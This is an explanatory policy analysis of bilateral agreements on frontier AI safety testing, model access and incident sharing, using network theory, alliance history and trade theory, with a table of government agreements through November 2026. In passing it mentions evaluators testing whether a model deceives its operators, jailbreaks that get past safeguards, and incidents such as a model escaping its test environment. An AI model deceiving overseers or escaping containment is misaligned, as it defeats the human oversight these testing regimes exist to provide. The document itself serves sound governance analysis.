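# Hub-and-spoke structure in bilateral agreements on AI safety testing, model access and incident sharing

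## What the agreements cover and what a hub-and-spoke network is

Since late 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a growing number of two-party agreements about the safety of advanced AI. In some, a company lets a government body test a model, often before its public release. In others, two governments agree to test models together or to share what they learn. The agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most are voluntary, and the signatories have published only part of what they agreed.

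Two-party agreements together form a network. In a hub-and-spoke network, nearly every agreement has the same government or company on one side. That party is the hub, its agreements are the spokes, and the other parties have few or no agreements with each other. This structure matters most when the hub restricts what it shares, because the others may then have no other partner to get it from.

### The institutes and why they have to ask

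An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom launched the first on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit, by turning a small government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release and already had two partners, the US institute and the government of Singapore. The United States had announced its institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. It counts seven jurisdictions with something similar by the autumn of 2024, though their resources varied widely. The UK had committed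 about £100 million to its institute, while the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

The central work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks and observing what it can do. Evaluators might test whether it can help an unskilled attacker break into a network, or whether it deceives the people operating it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed evaluation as one of the institute's three functions, alongside research and information exchange. The institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

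Why have a state tester at all? The UK government's answer in 2023 was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, with no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only governments can test for dangers to national security, since the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. (To judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent is any good, the tester has to know what good advice would be.)

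An unreleased model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so testers can reach it only if the developer opens a private connection for them. An institute without regulatory powers therefore has to ask for access. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, the UK body's early access depended on voluntary commitments by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers have published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can test them without an agreement.

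The two best-known institutes have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work would not change. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. FedScoop judged its main role "more or less the same". The centre was renamed again in 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"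 instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it signed its May 2026 agreements with developers as CAISI.

The mandate matters more than the names. According to NIST's current page for the centre, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing US dominance of international standards. A foreign institute that depends on the centre for information is therefore relying on a body with a competitive mandate as well as a scientific one.

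### Testing, use and incident reports

A government can get three quite different things out of an agreement, and announcements often run them together under the word "access".

Testing is the most familiar subject of these agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and states that developers frequently supply versions with "reduced or removed safeguards". These versions are useful because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A tester who asks such a model for help with an attack and gets a refusal learns that the safeguard held against that request, but very little about what the model could have done. That ability matters if somebody later finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards.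 A thorough tester therefore wants to test the model with safeguards off to measure its ability and with safeguards on to measure the protection.

Some testers also see how a developer works. The UK AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, in addition to pre-release access to their models. But there is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from a London defence and security think tank, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase. Two agreements that both provide for pre-deployment testing may therefore give testers quite different levels of access.

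Access for use means putting the model to work, above all in cyber defence, where a capable model can find flaws in a bank's or a ministry's software before an attacker does. RUSI treats these defenders as a separate community from independent evaluators and from governments that want to assess a model, and cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for them, as its example. Having one kind of access does not guarantee the other. An institute might test a model that no hospital in its country may use, and a company might use a model daily that its national institute has never examined. Being shut out leaves a tester knowing less about what is coming, but it leaves a defender without a tool while attackers may still have theirs.

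Incident reports describe events such as a model escaping its test environment or a criminal group being caught using a model. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Information sharing is a continuous exchange, in several directions, among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public authority after a qualifying event. An agreement to "share information" may well not commit the parties to reporting specific events by a set deadline.

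Onward sharing means passing information one has received to a third party. The UK government expected a good deal of it in the institute's founding paper. The institute might act as a "trusted intermediary" between companies that competition law and trade secrets keep from talking to each other. It would also share its results with other countries where a model was going to be deployed, so far as it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". What a country at the end of a spoke learns about the others depends almost entirely on that condition, because the information reaches it through the hub.

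### What holds the parties to their word

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) records what two parties intend to do. Its drafters usually avoid creating obligations that a court would enforce, and either side can normally withdraw without breaking the law. A contract creates enforceable obligations, and a party that fails to meet them may have to pay damages. A treaty similarly binds states. A legal duty comes from legislation and applies to developers even if they have signed no agreement.

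The US institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has also used other forms, such as a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, which NIST lists alongside a memorandum with the federal government's procurement agency. Legal duties come instead from the EU AI Act. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission's AI Office may demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts this published, statutory power with the US executive order of June 2026, under which the government gets a "voluntary" preview of certain models before everyone else and a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

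RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and what a tester finds could count against them. A voluntary institute may therefore see more than a regulator relying on a legal duty, and see it earlier, but only while the developer is willing. The parties to a memorandum can let it lapse without announcing it, so a list of signed memoranda is a poor guide to which agreements would survive a dispute.

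### Measuring the shape

Suppose A has an agreement with each of five other parties, B to F, and those five have none with each other. A is the hub, B to F are the spokes, and the network is a star. If B and C then sign an agreement with each other, they create a lateral tie, which is a link between two spokes that does not pass through the hub. If A then withdrew from all its agreements, D, E and F would have none left, but the one between B and C would remain.

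The number of ties a party has is its degree. In the late 1970s the sociologist Linton Freeman proposed a way of turning the degrees in a network into one number, its centralisation, for how far the ties gather on a single member:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_{max} - d_i)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

Here *n* is the number of members, *d_i* is the degree of member *i*, and *d_max* is the largest degree in the network. The numerator is the sum of the gaps between the largest degree and each member's degree. The denominator is the largest possible sum, which occurs in a star. There the hub has *n* − 1 ties and each of the *n* − 1 spokes has one, so the gap for each spoke is *n* − 2. Dividing by this sum keeps the result between 0 and 1.

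With six members, the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20. In the star, each of the five spokes has 4 fewer agreements than A, so the differences add up to 20 and the score is 20/20, or 1. After B and C sign an agreement with each other, they each have only 3 fewer than A, while D, E and F still have 4 fewer. The total drops to 18 and the score to 18/20, or 0.9.

| Network of six | Degrees | Sum of gaps | Centralisation |
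|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Star with one lateral tie | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Star with its spokes joined in a ring | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Every pair tied | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No ties at all | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each lateral tie added to this star lowers the score by 0.1, until all ten possible lateral ties are in place and the hub has no more ties than any other member. As the bottom two rows show, a score of 0 means only that the members are equally connected, whether all of them work with each other or none do.

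### Two layers, and what a count of ties misses

The agreements fall into two layers. Governments sign with each other in the first, usually through their institutes, and developers sign with governments in the second. The layers need to be measured separately because Freeman's formula assumes that any two members could sign with each other, while in the second layer only ties between a developer and a government count. Suppose there are three governments and three developers, one government has signed with all three developers, and there are no other agreements. This layer is as lopsided as it can be, yet the gaps add up to 12 and the score is only 0.6. For agreements between developers and governments, it is safer to look directly at how many ties each developer and each government has.

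The layers also affect each other. Writing in 2024, Araujo and colleagues placed the UK and US institutes "upstream", designing and running evaluations, and expected Japan, and perhaps the EU and Canada, to use work done elsewhere. One of their reasons was access to the leading companies. If they were right, a government with good ties to developers has something to offer other governments, so its agreements with developers help to explain its place among governments.

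A simple count of ties treats them all as equal. The US–UK agreement of 2024 covers joint tests, research findings, access to models and exchanges of staff, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. A statement of goodwill between two ministries would add just as much to each side's degree. A count can also include agreements that are mostly about other subjects. On the day it renamed its institute, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic, made by a different unit of government, that mostly concerned AI in public services and scientific research. Anyone counting UK–Anthropic agreements as evidence of safety testing would have to check its terms and probably leave it out.

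The more serious gap in a chart of signed agreements is that it leaves out power that rests on no agreement. RUSI recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and the company responded by suspending access for all customers. The US government did not have to be a party to a deal between Anthropic and a foreign user to stop it. The chart would show Washington as just one of Anthropic's partners, although it could interrupt the company's dealings with all the others.

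## Theory: why two-party agreements gather around a hub

A hub-and-spoke network can arise without anyone planning it, simply because each party signs the agreements that benefit it on balance and declines the rest. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) proved this in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* for a simple case they call the connections model. The model can be used to calculate how much spokes gain from a hub, and therefore when they would do better to deal with each other directly.

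### The connections model

Each party in the model has information that the others want. A direct tie to another party is worth δ, a number between 0 and 1. Reaching a party through one intermediary is worth δ², through two intermediaries δ³, and so on, because something gets lost at each step. Each tie costs c to each of the two parties that hold it. The payoff to party *i* is then

$$u_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \delta^{t_{ij}} - c\,k_i$$

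where *t_ij* is the number of steps on the shortest path from *i* to *j*, and *k_i* is the number of ties that *i* holds. A party that *i* cannot reach adds nothing.

A network is efficient if no other network gives a higher total payoff. It is stable if no party would gain by dropping a tie and no two unconnected parties would gain by forming one. Both parties must agree to form a tie, but either can end it alone, as with a memorandum of understanding.

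| Property of the star | Condition on the cost of a tie |
|---|---|
| Efficient | δ − δ² < c < δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ² |
| Stable | δ − δ² < c < δ |

The spokes set the lower limit on c, the cost of a tie. A direct tie between two spokes shortens the distance between them from two steps to one, which is worth δ − δ² to each, so they will not sign it if it costs more than that. The hub sets the upper limit for stability, because it keeps a tie only if its direct link to that spoke, worth δ, covers the cost. If c is above δ but below the upper limit for efficiency, a star would be best for the group, but the hub will not maintain it, because each tie connects the hub to only one spoke while connecting that spoke to everyone else.

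In an example with six parties, A is the hub, B to F are the spokes, δ = 0.6 and c = 0.4. Each spoke gets 0.6 from the hub and 0.36 from each of the four other spokes, minus 0.4 for its one tie, for a net of 1.64. The hub nets 0.2 on each of its five ties, or 1.0 in total, and is the worst-off member because it bears the burden of five ties while each spoke bears that of one. If B and C signed with each other, each would gain 0.24 but lose 0.4 for the new tie, a net loss of 0.16, so they have no reason to sign.

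With four parties and the same figures, the star is stable, but so is a line in which each party deals only with its neighbours. Which network forms can therefore depend on who happens to sign first.

### When the hub stops passing information on

Jackson and Wolinsky assume that information always travels onward, but real agreements often restrict onward sharing, and this changes the result. Suppose A still shares information with each spoke but passes nothing on. Each spoke then gets 0.6 from A and nothing from the other spokes, which leaves 0.2 after the 0.4 cost of the tie. A direct tie between B and C would also give each of them 0.6 at a cost of 0.4, so both would gain another 0.2 by signing it.

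| Network of six | Each spoke | Hub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, hub passes information on | 1.64 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Star, hub passes nothing on | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Every pair tied | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Whether B and C gain from a lateral tie therefore depends on how much the hub, A, passes on. With these figures, they gain if A passes on less than about 56 per cent of the value of what each could learn about the other. A's own payoff is 1.0 whether or not it shares, so it has no incentive in the model to do so. The spokes would have to get a promise from A to share, or offer it something in return.

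The spokes may also replace one hub with another. Suppose A passes nothing on and forbids its partners to repeat what it tells them, but B is willing to share what it learns from C, D, E and F. Those four then do better if each signs with B than if they all sign with each other. Each keeps its tie to A and nets 1.48.

A hub that charges for its position runs a similar risk. Jackson and Wolinsky consider a three-party case in which both spokes pay the hub, with payments that reflect equal bargaining power. With δ at 0.6 and c at 0.3, a spoke nets 0.66 if the hub charges nothing, and a direct tie to the other spoke would reduce that to 0.60. If the hub charges each spoke 0.12, a spoke nets only 0.54, so the direct tie becomes worth forming, although it leaves the three parties worse off in total.

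These results rest on large simplifications. In the example, all parties are equally valuable partners, but in AI one or two may hold most of what the rest want. If neither B nor C has a frontier developer, an agreement between them cannot replace access to someone else's frontier model. The theoretical model also leaves out coercion, so no spoke is threatened for signing with another. It leaves out secrecy too, whereas real spokes may not know how much the hub is withholding and may value information less once others have it.

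The connections model also assumes that partners don't compete for the hub's time. Jackson and Wolinsky cover that competition in a separate model, in which researchers write papers in pairs and divide their time equally among projects. Six researchers get the highest total payoff as three separate pairs, with 3 each. In a star the hub gets 7 and each spoke 1.4, because a spoke gives the hub all its time and gets a fifth of the hub's time back. Any two spokes would gain by starting a project together. This model probably fits joint testing better than the connections model does, because testing uses up scarce staff. A hub may therefore work badly for running tests even if it works well for circulating reports.

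### Separate alliances in Asia

Governments may also choose a hub-and-spoke structure because it gives them control. The United States signed separate alliances with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, although in Europe it had joined a single multilateral alliance, NATO. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) argues that Washington wanted to restrain its new allies as well as protect them. It feared that fiercely anticommunist rulers might start wars to strengthen their position at home and drag the United States in. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations also believed that if one small country fell to communism, others could follow. They judged that tight bilateral alliances would make it easier to restrain these rulers than a regional body would. Cha uses "powerplay" to mean an unequal alliance built to control the weaker ally.

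Izumikawa, in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020), disputes the account of what Washington wanted. US planning documents show that the Eisenhower administration was still working for a multilateral pact after it had signed the bilateral treaties. A December 1954 policy paper called for a collective defence arrangement that would include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines, which the administration hoped would reduce its own burden. Izumikawa argues that the allies themselves did much to produce the hub-and-spoke structure. Each could get far more security from the United States than from the other allies, and the more it got, the less it wanted ties with them, an effect he calls a negative connection.

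The documents are strong evidence against the view that Washington simply preferred spokes, though control may still have been one motive for the treaties. The disagreement matters for predicting lateral ties, meaning ties between spokes. If Cha is right, a hub will tend to resist them. On Izumikawa's account, a hub may even welcome them when they reduce its burden, and the spokes will want them most when they doubt the hub's commitment. His mechanism is close to the connections model, in which a lateral tie adds little while the hub supplies what the spokes need.

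By 2024 the allies had many more joint arrangements. Hemmings, in *Wither the hub and spokes system?*, lists a new US–Japan–Philippines group alongside AUKUS (Australia, the UK and the US), the Quad (the US, Japan, Australia and India) and three-way arrangements linking the US and Japan with Australia, the UK or South Korea. The Hinrich Foundation's *Impossible trinity drives geoeconomic hedging in Southeast Asia* (2024) likewise described the Philippine summit as seeming to tie more spokes together. But the United States belongs to every group on Hemmings's list. The allies have more contact with each other than they did in the 1950s, but much of it includes the United States, and such groups would be a weak substitute if it withdrew.

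### How a hub gains in trade

The hub does worse than its spokes in the connections model but better in trade theory. Suppose A has separate free-trade agreements with B and C, while B and C still charge a 10 per cent tariff on each other's goods. A firm in A can sell in all three countries without paying a tariff, while a firm in B can do so only at home and in A. The firm in A can also buy parts from both partners duty-free. A company that wants one factory to serve all three markets will therefore tend to put it in A, even if the countries are the same size and have the same wages.

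The Canadian economist Ronald Wonnacott drew attention to this problem in the early 1990s, when the United States had a free-trade agreement with Canada and might have signed a separate one with Mexico. A 2004 monograph on East Asia took its title, *The spoke trap*, from the same concern. The concern extended beyond small countries. Wang, Sanders and Chen (2005) set out a strategy for China against hub-and-spoke bilateralism in *The Wave of Regional Trade Agreements in East Asia*.

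The two theories differ because they make different assumptions about what can pass through the hub. In the connections model, spokes benefit from each other through A. In trade, rules of origin stop B from sending its goods to C duty-free by way of A, so only A has duty-free access to the combined market. An AI agreement that forbids onward sharing has much the same effect on information, because spokes can't learn from each other through the hub, which alone receives information from all of them.

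Lateral agreements can spread quickly once they begin. In Baldwin's (2026) "domino theory", each new trade agreement increases both the loss from staying outside and the gain from joining, which leads to further agreements. He argues that President Trump's tariffs helped drive this process by sending other countries in search of new markets, and points to the EU's agreements with India and the South American bloc Mercosur. He also offers the conjecture that these regional deals might rescue the multilateral trading system. The argument may not carry over fully to AI, because India and the EU each have a large market to offer the other, while two states without frontier developers have nothing comparable to exchange.

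### Watching and cutting off

A state that controls a hub may be able to use it against others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways: the state can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a state gains from its position in the network. On that definition, a state can benefit without cutting anyone off, so long as the others believe that it might.

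SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, is one of Farrell and Newman's two main cases. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a messaging system that a New York competitor was developing. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT had become a hub itself, and the United States and its allies could oblige it to hand over information and to exclude their targets.

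A state can use a hub this way only if others find the hub hard to bypass, the state has physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and the state's own laws and institutions let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman's other case, the internet, shows why the last condition matters. The United States could watch other states by making the companies at the centre of the network provide information, but it could not cut those states off because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that the companies do so.

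Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to fade, arguing that global networks had several possible hubs and that the gaps between other members would fill in over time. Farrell and Newman reply that newcomers tend to join whoever already has the most ties, and that a rival hub has to persuade many members to move at once. They accept that networks may change in the longer term. They chose two cases in which hubs had formed, as a plausibility probe, so their evidence explains how a hub can be used as a weapon better than it shows how often networks form without one.

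The argument fits AI at least partly, because the leading American developers are within US jurisdiction and the access restrictions of 2026 showed that Washington was ready to use that authority. It is less clear whether other countries can bypass those developers. Farrell and Newman exempt markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and open-weight models come close to meeting those conditions for any task they can do well enough. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that followed a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, treats this as a central uncertainty. The United States gains great leverage if a few developers pull far ahead, but much less if open models keep up.

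The memo also describes a possible "third stack", a set of AI systems that middle powers would buy and run together to avoid depending on either the United States or China. Washington might see this as a security threat and so have a reason to make bilateral deals that keep the group from forming. Cha's argument about Asia relies on a similar idea, that a large state can manage smaller ones more easily one at a time.

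A hub has less freedom to cut others off if it needs them too. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) compares two American initiatives in this respect. The American AI Exports Program would sell packages of chips, cloud services and models, with the United States as the hub and its partners as endpoints. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on the AI supply chain, recruits other countries as co-producers, and a country that makes an essential part has some leverage over the others. Chavez acknowledges that not every country can make one. The Stanford memo adds that a state may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

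### What a hub does well

The most obvious advantage of a hub is that it requires fewer agreements. Twenty parties need 19 agreements to form a star and 190 to connect every pair. In the six-party example, a star whose hub shares freely has a total value of 9.2, compared with 6.0 for the fully connected network. SWIFT's founders replaced slow, insecure telegram and telex services with a common system, which served them better than hundreds of private arrangements would have.

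Expertise also builds up at the centre. Farrell and Newman cite research on innovation which found that the best-connected members of a network learn more, because more information reaches them, and that others then seek them out. Similarly, an institute that has tested dozens of models is likely to recognise problems that a new institute would miss. A small country might reasonably rely on that institute's reports instead of running weaker tests itself.

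A hub also helps with secrecy and speed. Each additional institute that holds dangerous test material or a developer's unreleased model is another place it could leak from. In an emergency, a hub can warn all its partners directly, without first getting twenty governments to agree on the wording.

Each of these advantages brings a risk. A leak at the hub exposes everyone's secrets. Partners that rely on one institute's tests will all miss whatever it misses. A failure at the centre also spreads widely. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two undersea cables off Egypt and, as Farrell and Newman recount, shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

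Timing is the harder problem, because a lateral tie seems wasteful while the hub is reliable. In the example, the tie leaves each spoke 0.16 worse off for as long as the hub passes information on, and 0.2 better off if the hub stops. Two spokes that could sign an agreement the day after a stoppage would be right to wait. If building the tie takes a year, they have to decide beforehand, and on these figures the tie is worthwhile only if they put the chance of a stoppage above 44 per cent. That threshold would be lower if a stoppage did serious harm in the meantime. The case for lateral ties therefore depends more on how much damage a stoppage would do before the spokes could respond than on how likely it is.

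### Can a state in between act as a broker?

A smaller state might avoid being a spoke by making itself useful to both great powers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can do this in AI. The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about systems that even their developers do not fully understand. They and others therefore need institutions to certify, audit and translate between different sets of rules, and a technically capable state with ties to both sides could provide them.

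South Korea shows the limits of this most clearly. Its chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have plants in China that use American equipment. When the US tightened its export controls from 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let the companies keep supplying those plants. Tran reads this as successful hedging, since both powers needed Korean chips. The waivers gave Korea time, but the US, as the hub, could still end them by executive decision, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might.

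Tran credits India with using the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi to shift discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and with carrying that language into later negotiations. That is influence over an agenda, which a state can have without passing anything between Washington and Beijing. None of Tran's three cases contains a convincing example of brokerage, such as a test result, warning or commitment that one of them accepted from the other only because a third state had vouched for it. Tran uses network theory to guide interpretation, without formal modelling, and does not claim that a more central position leads directly to more leverage.

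A broker profits from a structural hole, a gap between two parties that have no direct tie. *Structural holes in social networks* examines whether such profits can last when the other parties are free to form ties themselves. In Jackson and Wolinsky's three-party example, the profits do not last if a direct tie takes little enough effort to form. Tran notes that the United States and China remain directly linked through trade, standards bodies and finance, so a go-between would have to offer something those channels cannot.

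Singapore has the best claim of the three, though as a regional hub. It has had a published framework for governing AI since 2019, runs certification schemes and tries to make international standards fit with the data rules of its Southeast Asian neighbours. Much of the region's data also passes through its cables and data centres. Those neighbours could rely on Singapore's certificates whether or not either great power accepted them.

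## Agreements between governments: who has signed with whom

Between April 2024 and November 2026, nine pairs of governments (counting the European Union as one government) announced arrangements that mention AI testing, evaluation or the exchange of information about advanced models. The United Kingdom belongs to five of these pairs and the United States to three, with the UK-US pair counted in both totals. Only two pairs, Singapore with the EU and Canada with South Korea, include neither country.

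US–UK and UK–Canada appear twice in the table because each pair later announced a second document.

| Date | Parties | Main bodies named | What they promise | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Apr 2024 | US–UK | The two AI safety institutes | A shared approach to evaluation, at least one joint test, information sharing | Summary of a memorandum |
| 20 May 2024 | UK–Canada | The two institutes | Sharing of testing expertise, secondments, shared computing power | Full joint statement |
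| 6 Nov 2024 | Singapore–UK | The two institutes | Joint research, information sharing, joint development of testing frameworks | Press release |
| 20 Nov 2024 | Singapore–EU | Singapore's institute, EU AI Office | Information exchange, joint testing of general-purpose models | Press release |
| 18 Sep 2025 | US–UK | CAISI, UK AISI | Work on measurement and standards, better understanding of the most advanced models, staff exchanges | Full text |
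| 28 Oct 2025 | US–Japan | CAISI, Japan's institute | Work on measurement and standards, better understanding of advanced models and their applications | Full text |
| 29 Oct 2025 | US–South Korea | CAISI, South Korea's institute | Work on measurement and standards | Official US record and summary |
| 25 May 2026 | UK–Australia | The two institutes | Sharing of information on model capabilities, work on best practice in evaluation | Press release |
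| 8 Jul 2026 | Canada–South Korea | The two institutes | Exchange of information on risks, methods and evaluations | Press release |
| 13 Oct 2026 | UK–Canada | The two institutes | Regular exchanges on capabilities and risks, a plan to explore coordinated evaluations | News story |
| 12 Nov 2026 | UK–Norway | UK AISI, AI Norway | A plan to explore sharing best practice in testing | Full text |

Nine pairs is a minimum. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* mentions similar British agreements with research bodies across the world's major economies but doesn't name them. The American deals with Japan and South Korea also aim to "refocus" partnerships between the institutes, which had evidently been working together already.

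### What the first agreements promised

The US and UK governments signed first. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which would require no special access from its developer. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Because sharing is subject to contracts, UK AISI may be unable to give its results even to its American partner if it has promised a developer confidentiality.

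The two governments also committed to similar collaborations with other countries and to building links between countries on AI safety. Their stated aim was a more connected network than a hub with spokes. The first British agreement with Canada fitted that aim. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries announced that their institutes would also work with the American one on research into protecting the social systems that use AI.

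Singapore signed with both the UK and the EU in November 2024, two weeks apart. The UK agreement provides for joint development of testing frameworks and sets out pathways for handling information sharing and intellectual property, according to *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The EU arrangement goes further on testing. The ministry's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists joint tests of general-purpose models' capabilities, limitations and risks as an area of cooperation. This is the clearest promise of joint testing in the table, and neither the US nor the UK is a party to it.

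The published terms contain little on whether a government can pass what it learns from one partner to another, which largely determines a hub's value to its spokes. The terms between Singapore and the EU allow for exchanges of expertise with universities, companies and other government agencies, but leave unclear whether Singapore could share with the EU what it had learned from the UK.

### Three American deals

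In September and October 2025 the Trump administration signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea. Each is a broad memorandum on science and technology that includes a clause on the AI institutes and also covers subjects such as quantum computing and 6G mobile networks.

Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK, the two institutes would work on standards and metrology (the science of measurement), exchange staff, and improve their understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities". The Japanese deal, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), has a different emphasis.

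The stated aim of the US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal is to promote innovation, and a better understanding of models is meant "to drive continued AI adoption", according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database. The deal does not provide for staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes. For South Korea, the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) puts coordinated AI exports ahead of the institutes' work on measurement and standards.

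The British and Japanese texts contain no promise to test models jointly or report incidents, and the White House summary of the Korean deal mentions none. Work on measurement is still useful because institutes need common methods before they can rely on each other's results. But Japan could agree with the United States on how to measure a model's hacking ability without ever learning what CAISI had found in an unreleased model.

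The deals are not binding. Either side can leave the British or Japanese deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date. The British deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, so a trade dispute could delay the institutes' new programme. Such a dispute would not cancel the 2024 memorandum, because the two governments stated that the new deal left existing agreements unchanged.

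Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed for the United States, presented the Japanese deal as a model. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," he said in Japan, adding that the United States sought bilateral agreements instead. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, also quotes Cole Donovan, a former White House official, who thought such cooperation could take years to produce tangible results. According to asiae.co.kr (2026), the US and South Korea agreed in February 2026 to launch a working group to implement their deal.

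### The UK–Canada renewal

The British and Canadian governments renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) both call it a renewal, and the Cabinet Office promises a "strengthened focus" on sharing information about frontier AI. The changes from the May 2024 terms are more mixed than these descriptions suggest.

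| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Create ways to share expertise that supports existing tests | Establish regular exchanges on methods; explore coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore exchanges |
| Computing power | Share resources, including UK AISI's priority access to a national facility | No mention |
| Standards | Exchange information on each country's work | Collaborate on interoperable standards |
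| Sensitive information | No mention | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |

The governments' firmest commitments in the renewal are to share information. They will establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and improve their arrangements for sharing information. Joint work on a model remains something to explore, as do staff exchanges, for which the two countries had promised practical measures in 2024. Judging by the British news story, the partnership has become stronger on information and weaker on shared resources, though the signed terms may contain more.

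The reference to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is new. The partnership gives the British and Canadian governments an established way to handle sensitive reports, which a new agreement between AI institutes would otherwise have to create. Britain and Australia could use it just as readily. The most sensitive part of the British–Canadian tie may therefore run through a partnership that includes the United States. The announcement does not specify which channels the two governments would use or whether the other members would see the reports.

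On standards, the governments want to enable "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This is weaker than mutual recognition, in which states agree to accept each other's test results or certificates. Canada has not promised to accept a UK AISI evaluation in place of its own. Common standards would make such a promise easier to give later, because each side would know what the other's tests covered.

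### The UK–Norway statement

The UK and Norway published the full text of their agreement, which is much more tentative. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed in Oslo on 12 November 2026, the ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas". The statement lists six areas, including computing infrastructure and defence, and only one concerns the testing bodies.

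In that area, UK AISI and AI Norway would share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The national cyber agencies, Britain's NCSC and Norway's NSM, would handle cybersecurity. The ministers had committed only to explore these steps and "other opportunities for practical cooperation".

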